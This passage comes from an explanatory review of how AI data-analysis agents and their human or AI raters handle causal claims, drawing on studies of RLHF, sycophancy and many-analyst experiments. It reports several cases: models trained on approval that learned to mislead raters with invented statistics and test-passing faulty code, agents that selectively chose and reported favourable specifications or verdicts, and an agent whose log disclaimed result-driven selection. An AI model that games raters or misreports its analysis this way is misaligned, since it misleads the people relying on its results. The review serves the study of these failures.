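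The contract could help raters notice the omissions that Virk and Liu's participants missed. A rater may not think of holidays while reading a fluent explanation of sales peaks, but can easily see that the analyst left "What else changed at the same time?" blank. The checklist tool for junior journal reviewers worked similarly and helped them catch many more problems, although it also increased false alarms.

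However, it can't reveal a change that nobody documented. Ashton also warns that an analyst might simply ask the AI whether the data meet the requirements and get a confident yes. A team that wants a favorable result may revise its commitments once they become inconvenient, so Ashton recommends that someone independent check the work.

Ashton acknowledges that the contract has had no systematic field test. A planned follow-up will examine whether AI models write differently about valid and invalid analyses, but that wouldn't show whether analysts who complete a contract make fewer errors, or whether raters who read one catch more errors.

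### Does it matter that an AI made the mistake?

People might also judge the same work differently if they know it came from an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, and the researchers randomly attributed the score to a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

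The score of 5 was always wrong. The teachers could easily work out the right grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The right grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the right one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

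| Original score | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger error, based on the difference after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, specialties and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient scores, the AI label made no clear difference, but that estimate is imprecise.

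The researchers suggest that the teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they considered it competent. This explanation is less convincing than the effect itself, because the teachers rated competence only after grading, and on average they rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those comfortable with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

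The result may not carry over to causal claims, because judging them is much harder than grading five marked answers. Goulas and colleagues note that uncertainty could make people either rely more on the AI or think more independently. If the result does carry over, companies shouldn't assume that staff who are comfortable with AI will be its best critics. They could also hide from raters whether a person or an agent wrote an analysis, but this would probably solve only a small part of the problem, because the teachers made large errors under both labels.

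## What a model learns when raters prefer spurious findings

A manager who approves a flawed analysis may make one bad decision. If a developer trains a model on that approval, the mistake can carry over into the analyses the model writes for everyone else. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how it works after a model has learned to follow instructions:

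1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The scores have to match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behavior.

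In the usual version of step 2, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If many raters compare the same two answers, the fitted gap is:

score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

In step 3, the optimal solution multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model change a lot.

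### A worked illustration

In this invented example, an agent analyzes tests of new button colors that have no effect on sales. In 10% of its reports, it finds a "significant" effect in some subgroup and recommends the new color. In the other 90%, it reports no effect. Raters compare one report of each kind and prefer the spurious finding 60% of the time, perhaps because it gives them something to act on.

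The raters chose the spurious finding 6 times in 10, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a spurious report by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 57.7. The odds rise from 0.111 (10 to 90) to 6.41, which raises the probability of a spurious report from 10% to about 86%.

If the raters had split evenly, the gap would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the model would still write spurious reports 10% of the time.

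| Raters who prefer the spurious finding | Reward gap | Spurious reports after training, β = 0.1 | Spurious reports after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 45% | 14% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 86% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches the best possible solution, and that nothing else affects the reward. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The 60% figure is also invented. In experiments, people often accept causal claims from correlational studies, but they didn't have to choose between a spurious report and an honest one.

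Raters also catch some spurious findings more easily than others. Suppose half of the agent's spurious reports are absurd and half are plausible, and raters prefer the absurd ones to an honest report 10% of the time and the plausible ones 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the absurd reports practically disappear, while the plausible ones rise from 5% to 76% of all reports. The same raters would then catch a smaller share of the errors, because the remaining errors are the ones they miss.

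### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of reports and choose the wrong one in 120. In 200 of the pairs, one report presents a spurious finding and the other honestly reports no effect. If the errors are random, about 24 fall among those 200 pairs, and raters choose the honest report 88% of the time. The reward model then learns to score honest reports higher, though by a smaller margin than it would with perfect labels. But if all 120 errors fall among those 200 pairs, raters prefer the spurious finding 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 88% in both cases, so a developer who checks only that figure can't tell them apart.

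Collecting more labels helps with random errors, because the majority becomes clearer. With systematic errors, it only measures the wrong preference more precisely.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows how much random error in its training labels a reward model can tolerate. The model's accuracy on a standard test was 80% with a quarter of the labels corrupted at random and 72% with three quarters corrupted. With completely random labels, it was 53%, close to guessing.

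Developers can also correct for random errors, but the correction can increase the share of spurious reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that assumes every label has the same known chance of being wrong. A developer who applied this method using the 12% error rate above would treat the 60% preference for spurious findings as a 63% preference weakened by random errors. With β = 0.1, the share of spurious reports would then rise to 96% instead of 86%.

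Errors in real preference data don't seem to be evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a well-known human preference dataset, are unreliable, and notes that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests. Some of that disagreement is about taste, so 39% isn't an error rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common problem with such data.

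### Evidence from answers that agree with the user

The best evidence that ratings shape a model's behavior in this way comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if raters favor agreement strongly enough, the reward model will give it higher scores, and training on those scores will make the model more sycophantic. The proof assumes unlimited data and exact training, so they also tested the result on real models.

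They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing replies scored higher on average, and more truthful where corrections did. So the same process can improve a model if raters prefer corrections, as they seem to have done for most of these questions.

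An analyst's client often hopes for a particular answer too, and a report that confirms it may get better ratings as a result. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. In the button-color example, a penalty of 0.405 on spurious reports would be just enough to stop them from becoming more common. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect spurious reports, and a developer who had one wouldn't need to rely on raters to judge them.

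### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could see the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

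For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was fitted to general preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, and the other to people's judgments of arguments in this task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters tended to write simple tests.

| | Change in approval | Change in true accuracy | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
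|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little change | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | Little change | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. With the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

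The tasks didn't include data analysis, but some of the misleading answers would fit easily into an analyst's report. The trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and one rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also made subtler causal fallacies than the original model. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One program passed four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

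When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy increased and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the misleading answers came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had little chance of being right on the reading task. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

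They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to incomplete passages, accuracy was near chance, though they no longer saw it fall as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). But Chandna and colleagues object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training.

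That objection is convincing about the size of the effect. The raters did accept more wrong answers, but a properly trained model might have produced fewer misleading ones.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check everything. Their argument partly applies to data analysis, since a rater who gets only the agent's report is like a reward model that never sees the passage. But the agent has the data, while the model in the experiment was missing most of the text. Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both models, so their rerun can't show what happens when only the writer can see the evidence.

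### Can automatic checks replace the ratings?

Developers no longer depend on human ratings alone. They can reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer. They can also have an AI grader score answers, sometimes against written principles such as "do not claim a cause without a design that supports it". Another option is to use labels from people who have watched two AI systems debate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes automatic checks as a complement to human feedback that captures only a narrow part of quality.

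*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used several of these methods to train a data-analysis agent. The agent has to link each basic claim to a value its code computed, and the software rejects any claim linked to a value that doesn't exist. During training, the agent earned reward for code that ran without errors. An AI verifier scored each step from one claim to the next, and an AI judge scored the final answer against a known one.

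| Training | Overall score on four benchmarks | Claims supported by the evidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Reward for code, reasoning steps and final answer | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the agent worse on both measures, while rewarding the steps as well improved both. A developer therefore can't expect well-supported reports just from replacing ratings with an answer key.

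The link to a computed value would make it harder for an agent to invent statistics. But as Jin and colleagues point out, the link proves only where a number came from, and the agent can still describe the number misleadingly. In the saved-lists example, the software could trace the 5% cancellation rate to 10 of 200 customers. To reject the claim that "the feature cuts cancellations", the AI verifier would have to notice that it doesn't follow from the two rates.

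| Claim in a report | What an automatic check can score |
|---|---|
| "5% of feature users cancelled" | The calculation, by recounting the records |
| "p = 0.03" | The arithmetic, by rerunning the test |
| "We planned this analysis in advance" | Only whether it matches a dated plan or complete logs |
| "Customers were randomly assigned" | Whether the assignment records support it, if they exist |
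| "The feature cuts cancellations" | The answer itself only if the developer already knows it, for example from a simulation |

Even the checks in the first two rows have limits. A recount repeats the agent's mistake if it uses the same wrong definition of "cancelled", and a correctly calculated p-value can still be the lowest from 36 attempts.

AI graders can judge the wording of a causal claim, but they can also have systematic preferences. On one benchmark of research reports, an AI judge gave Claude 4.5 Opus an average content score of 4.68 when it only read the files and 3.67 when it could also run code. Jin and colleagues think the judge preferred flowing prose to structured output. If so, training on its scores would reward style, which human raters may also reward. AI models have also treated p = 0.05 as a sharp cutoff, a mistake experts make, so an AI grader could reward that mistake.

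Simulated data would avoid this problem for some causal claims, because the reward wouldn't depend on raters' preferences. A developer could generate customer records in which heavy use reduces cancellations and saved lists do nothing, then reward the agent for reporting that the lists have no effect. The developer would also have to include features that do reduce cancellations, or the agent could earn full reward by always reporting no effect. Success on simulations wouldn't guarantee good judgment on real data, where the important confounder may be missing from the records.

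## One immigration dataset, opposing conclusions and expert review

A developer who simulates data knows the right answer, but with real data the answer is often unknown, and competent analysts can disagree about which analysis to run. A rater may therefore see two reports that draw opposite conclusions from the same data, with no obvious mistake in either.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test whether immigration makes people less supportive of social policies such as public health care. Every team received the same survey data from 31 mostly rich countries. Respondents had said whether the government should be responsible for six things, including jobs, housing and health care. The teams also received figures on the "stock" of immigrants (their share of each country's population) and the "flow" (the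 change in that share). Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

The teams produced estimates from 1,253 models. Counting every team equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and just over half could not be distinguished from zero. The teams' written conclusions also differed. There were 89 in total, because some teams drew separate conclusions for immigrant stock and flow. In 54 of them, the teams rejected the idea that immigration lowers support, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said that the data could not test it.

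The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' verdicts, so researchers seem to have interpreted similar results differently.

Whether the researchers' politics influenced their findings is disputed. Before the analysis, they had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports an average estimate of 0.014 for teams that favored relaxed laws, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that favored tougher ones. The difference became larger and statistically significant after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reports that a coding error had effectively excluded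 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. The effect was no longer significant after Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply.

### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Experimenters can use prompts to assign political views to AI agents, though they can't randomly assign them to human researchers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told 20 copies of Claude Code that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. They told another 20 the opposite. They asked both groups for a rigorous analysis but did not ask for a particular result.

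Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The agents estimated how much support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Their estimates differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs. The pro-immigration agents' estimates averaged 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimates, a gap of 2 percentage points in support. Miao and colleagues calculate a gap of 0.028 between human teams with opposing views, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

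That percentage is less reliable than the gap among the agents. The human results are disputed, and their units may not match the agents'. Breznau and colleagues expressed the human estimates in standard deviations, while the agents reported changes in probability. Miao and colleagues quote one human estimate of −0.35. If that were a change in probability, one extra percentage point of immigrants would cut support by 35 percentage points, so the human figures are probably still in standard deviations.

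Miao and colleagues tested whether the agents were responding to a real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures between countries and survey years. This removed any link between immigration and attitudes, but the agents with opposing beliefs still reported estimates 0.008 apart, so the gap must have come from the agents' choices.

The same pattern appeared when agents studied coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. On the immigration question, it also appeared with OpenAI's Codex, and when every agent had to use the same measures of immigration and welfare support.

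### How the gap grew

Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next. For example, two agents ran similar simple regressions and found that more immigration was associated with less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as consistent evidence of a negative effect. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were confounding the result, and decided to compare each country with itself over time.

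That suspicion was reasonable. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, and a good reviewer might have raised the same objection. But the agent raised it after getting a result that didn't fit its belief, while the other agent got a similar result and didn't raise it. Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people read the gun-control table in the same way, looking harder when the easy answer is unwelcome.

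The agents also favored measures that tended to support their beliefs. Analyses using the stock of immigrants usually gave negative estimates, while those using the flow were more likely to give positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Both measures are defensible, and the human teams had used both.

Agents then widened the gap further by choosing which specification to report. In all four topics, the specification they chose was closer to their assigned belief than the average of their last round. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 immigration specifications that had passed an AI review, including some from agents with no assigned belief. Of the estimates, 71% were negative and about 29% were positive, so an agent choosing from a similar mix could report either result.

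### What the expert reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues then tested whether reviewers would object to the 160 reported analyses from all four topics. Codex reviewed all 160, and people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed a random sample of 40, with three people per analysis. They didn't know that an AI had done the analyses or which belief it had been given.

| | Result |
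|---|---|
| Passed by the AI reviewer | 137 of 160 (86%) |
| Passed by at least two of three experts | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Average pass rate of the individual experts | 69% |
| Agreement between pairs of experts (AC1) | 0.30 |
| AI reviewer agreed with the expert majority | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The AI reviewer passed analyses from both sides at similar rates. Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses and that the problem is selective exploration and reporting.

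The experts' low agreement makes the first part of that conclusion less certain. AC1 measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a 69% pass rate, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two experts gave the same answer for about 60% of the analyses. Two people who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree on 57% (0.69² + 0.31²). A majority of three such people would pass 77% of the analyses, almost the same as the 78% that the experts passed.

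The experts rarely agreed on which analyses were flawed, and the majority vote made the work look more widely accepted than it was. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority 70% of the time, but a reviewer who passed every analysis would have agreed 78% of the time (31 of 40).

The review was also a narrow test. The experts read structured summaries that listed the outcome, immigration measure, countries, control variables and statistical method. The examples Miao and colleagues published contain no code or estimates. An AI agent had already checked each analysis and corrected its error margins where necessary, so unedited agent reports might have done worse in the review.

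The instructions were lenient on causal claims too. Reviewers had to pass an analysis if a competent researcher could defend it as a reasonable way to answer the question, and they were not supposed to fail it for limitations that any analysis of the same observational data would share. An expert could therefore pass an analysis and still doubt that immigration had caused the change in attitudes. Because the researchers planted no errors in the 40 analyses, the study can't show how many flaws the experts would have caught.

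Even a perfect reviewer could not have found the selection from these summaries, because a specification looks the same whether the agent ran only that one or picked it from 100. The final code wouldn't help either, because the agents had to submit a script that reproduced only the chosen specification, without comments. To see the difference, the reviewer would need the other 99 results. (Miao and colleagues propose using such results to calculate an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that could have been reported.)

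Reviewers may do better when they compare several analyses. In the study of 73 teams, participants ranked descriptions of four or five other teams' models without seeing the results. Borjas and Breznau found that models from both pro- and anti-immigration teams scored lower than those from moderate teams. This finding comes from the same disputed reanalysis, and a lower average score doesn't show which models were biased. But it suggests that other researchers considered some of the choices behind extreme results weaker, even without seeing how the teams had made those choices.

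### When the verdict departs from the estimates

In Miao and colleagues' study, the problem was which estimate the agent reported. An agent can also report ordinary estimates but misstate what they show, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found with the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times with each of three prompts. The first was neutral, the second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit that hypothesis.

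| Runs that concluded "support" | Neutral prompt | Assigned belief | Told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The assigned belief barely changed the estimates. Both agents' averages moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from that belief. The small increases in "support" verdicts could easily be due to chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

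The instruction to seek support raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive from 10% to 90%. The average share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had become much stronger.

Codex mostly didn't follow the instruction in its verdicts. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore warn against generalizing from one agent to another.

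### Checking a verdict against a rule

A reader can catch this kind of failure if the analyst has said beforehand which results would count as support. One of Claude Code's plans under the neutral prompt had such a rule: conclude "support" if at least four of the six survey questions show a negative effect with p below 0.05. Here is how a rater could apply it to some invented estimates:

| The government should | Estimate | p-value | Counts as support? |
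|---|---|---|---|
| Provide jobs | −0.012 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Provide health care | −0.004 | 0.41 | No |
| Support the elderly | −0.003 | 0.52 | No |
| Support the unemployed | −0.010 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Reduce income differences | −0.006 | 0.22 | No |
| Provide housing | 0.002 | 0.70 | No |

Only two results count, so the verdict should be "lack of support". A sycophantic agent could instead justify a verdict of support by writing that five of the six effects point in the predicted direction, which is true and sounds convincing. But a rater who has the rule can reject that verdict by counting the results that qualify, without knowing how to run a regression.

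Claude Code made a similar argument in one of its real runs. Told to seek support, it noted that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction and adopted a rule that counted this as support. The estimates came from overlapping data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been from 18 independent estimates. In another run, Claude Code treated p = 0.10 as good enough.

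Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Claude Code included an explicit rule in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 when told to seek support. At least 10 of the 12 support-seeking runs without a rule concluded "support".

However, missing rules can't explain most of the change. Since 18 of the 20 runs concluded "support", at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. The agent also quoted its rule in only 2 of its 20 conclusions, down from 10. Writing a rule into the plan didn't ensure that the agent followed it, so someone other than the agent has to apply the rule to the estimates.

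The rater also has to check that the rule is reasonable. When told to seek support, Codex more often used rules that were satisfied if either the stock or the flow of immigrants had a significant negative effect, which gave the hypothesis two chances to succeed. It would be safer if the person requesting the analysis wrote the rule before the agent saw any data. A rule like the one above still treats p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 as completely different, but the agent can't move the threshold after seeing the results.

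Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test whether readers catch more bad verdicts when they have a rule. A rule would probably help because it is simple to check, provided that the report includes every planned estimate. But it would do little against the selection that Miao and colleagues found. If an agent reports one significant positive estimate out of 100 and concludes that the effect is positive, its verdict matches the reported estimate. To prevent such selection, the plan would have to fix the specification as well as the rule.

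### Why a belief mattered in one study but not the other

The two studies used the same survey and similar agents, but an assigned belief shifted the estimates in only one of them. The most obvious explanation is the order of the work. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a full plan before running anything, then told them to follow it and not to tune the results. Miao and colleagues' agents saw their results after every round and could change their approach. Miao's agents hardly differed in the first round, before they had seen any estimates, which fits this explanation well.

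Miao and colleagues also emphasized the belief more. Their prompt described a scientist who approaches the analysis from a political perspective and trusts their own judgment about which findings are credible, and they reminded the agent of that perspective in every round. Alizadeh and colleagues added one sentence about the belief, and their task description mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect.

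Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which would normally give a smaller difference. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the estimates in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues used only the one each agent chose. Averaging can hide selection among estimates, but the verdicts in Alizadeh and colleagues' study hardly changed either.

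A third study suggests that the plan isn't the whole explanation. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, about soccer referees, AI-assisted programming and television news. They fixed the quantity to estimate but let the agents choose their methods. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but prompts that encouraged agents to look for confirmation had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged looking for confirmation.

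The results suggest that mentioning a belief once has little effect on an agent's conclusion, but asking the agent to support that belief can have a large effect. A belief may also matter if the agent keeps returning to it while choosing among many results. No one has yet tested this directly by giving agents Miao and colleagues' prompts and randomly requiring half of the agents to commit to a plan first. For now, a rater who wants to know how an agent reached its conclusion should ask for the exact prompt. Bertran and colleagues think researchers should disclose it along with their code and data.

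Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run. It excluded 21–23% of the runs with neutral, plausible or implausible framing, but 53–57% of those whose framing encouraged a search for confirmation. Removing these runs narrowed the differences in support but did not eliminate them. The experts who read Miao and colleagues' summaries had no such record of the search.

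### Where agents and human teams differ

Agents can repeat a many-analyst study cheaply, but they don't make quite the same choices as people. In *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld describes an experiment that gave AI models the same instructions as 164 human teams in an earlier finance study. The teams had estimated six yearly trends from one sample. Some human estimates were below −100,000% a year, while the 158 AI estimates had no such negative tail. Menkveld considers this difference harmless, or even an improvement. For a rater, though, an agent's mistakes may be less likely to show up as absurd numbers.

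Agents can also repeat the same modeling choices, which makes their results look more robust than they are. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, a quarter of the human teams included several Eastern European countries in at least one model, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. If the effect of immigration is different in Eastern Europe, 20 runs of the same agent could produce similar results and still miss that difference.

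## Correcting for the search behind a reported result

If there is no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 54% with 15 independent tests, 64% with 20 and 98% with 77. Gunsilius and colleagues measured false-positive rates in the same range, from 54% to 98%, when they asked four coding agents for a finding in data that contained none.

They simulated 100 randomized trials of an invented employment program. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and self-rated health, at 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

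| Agent | Main finding significant | Tests the agent counted (median) | Opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Opening gives a corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% | 10% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding.

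When the researchers ran the programs for GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new data without an effect, only 4–6% of the results were significant, as expected from a sound test. Nearly all the false positives therefore came from choosing what to report after seeing the results. The number of tests doesn't explain the differences between agents, since Claude Opus 5.5 counted the most tests and reported a significant finding least often.

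Asking for a "compelling" finding encourages this kind of selection, and a neutral prompt would probably give lower rates. But a manager who asks an agent for "the most interesting insight" is making much the same request. The problem also isn't limited to simulated data. GPT-6-Luna also reported significant findings in 97% of 102 datasets that the researchers made from three published experiments by shuffling the treatment or inventing one.

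### Why the agents' own corrections don't fix this

Most of the agents tried to correct for their search. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.6. Three of the four agents applied some correction to at least 96% of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But the agents never submitted the corrected p-value as their answer. Few reports mentioned the correction in the opening, so a rater who read only the first paragraph would usually have missed it.

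Moving the correction to the top of the report wouldn't be enough, because the number of tests depends on the data. Suppose an agent will run up to 20 tests but stops at the first significant one. If the first test gives p = 0.03, the agent counts one test and corrects nothing, although it would have run up to 19 more if that result hadn't been significant. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, including those it never ran.

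The number of specifications that agents counted varied widely when Gunsilius and colleagues gave them a classic dataset, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. GPT-6.1-Sol reported an effect on employment with p = 0.027, counted 26 specifications and corrected the p-value to 0.70. On random subsets of the same restaurants, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of those reruns, it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The original list was therefore too short to be valid, even though correcting for it had already made the result statistically insignificant.

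Correcting for the number of tests can also hide real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the program did raise employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. After its corrections, 30 of the 49 effects were still significant. When the researchers instead compared each p-value with those the agent had reported for this analysis when there was no effect, 39 were still significant.

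### Rerunning the agent

A human analyst can't repeat an analysis without remembering the first attempt. An agent can start again from the same prompt with no memory of it, and it also leaves behind a program that runs on other data. Gunsilius and colleagues use both features to measure how much the agent's choice depended on the results:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset, reports a p-value, and saves its chosen analysis as a program.
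2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved program on every one.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into two piles. A subsample is "favorable" if the program gives a p-value no higher than the reported one.
4. For a number of subsamples from each pile, the researcher starts a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt and lets it do the whole analysis again.
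5. Each copy describes the model and hypothesis it chose, then compares them with the original agent's.

If the copies choose the original analysis equally often in both piles, the choice didn't depend on how good the result looked. If they choose it more often in the favorable pile, the reported p-value is too low.

Step 4 takes the longest. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The copies also need a convincing dataset. In early tests, agents noticed that the documentation described more data than they had and spent time on the discrepancy, so the researchers adjusted the documentation as well.

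### Where the multiplier comes from

Call the reported p-value u. If there is no effect and the analysis was fixed in advance, the probability of a p-value of u or lower is simply u. But a rater sees this analysis only because the agent chose it. The relevant probability is therefore that of such a low p-value among datasets where the agent chooses this analysis. By Bayes' rule:

P(p ≤ u, given that the agent chose it) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen, given p ≤ u) / P(chosen) = u × λ

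The selection multiplier λ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is u or lower, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it. To estimate λ, let a₁ be the share of copies that chose the original analysis in the favorable pile, and a₀ the share in the other pile. With no effect, a fraction u of datasets would be favorable, so:

λ = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

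The researchers tried this with the survey data on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression for six welfare questions and reported the one about support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it had called its look at the other questions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". A rater who trusted that remark would have concluded that the reported result was not selected.

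The reported p-value was 0.0123. The copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). So λ = 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 2.42, and the corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42 = 0.030, which is still significant. This matches the published figure of 0.0299 apart from rounding.

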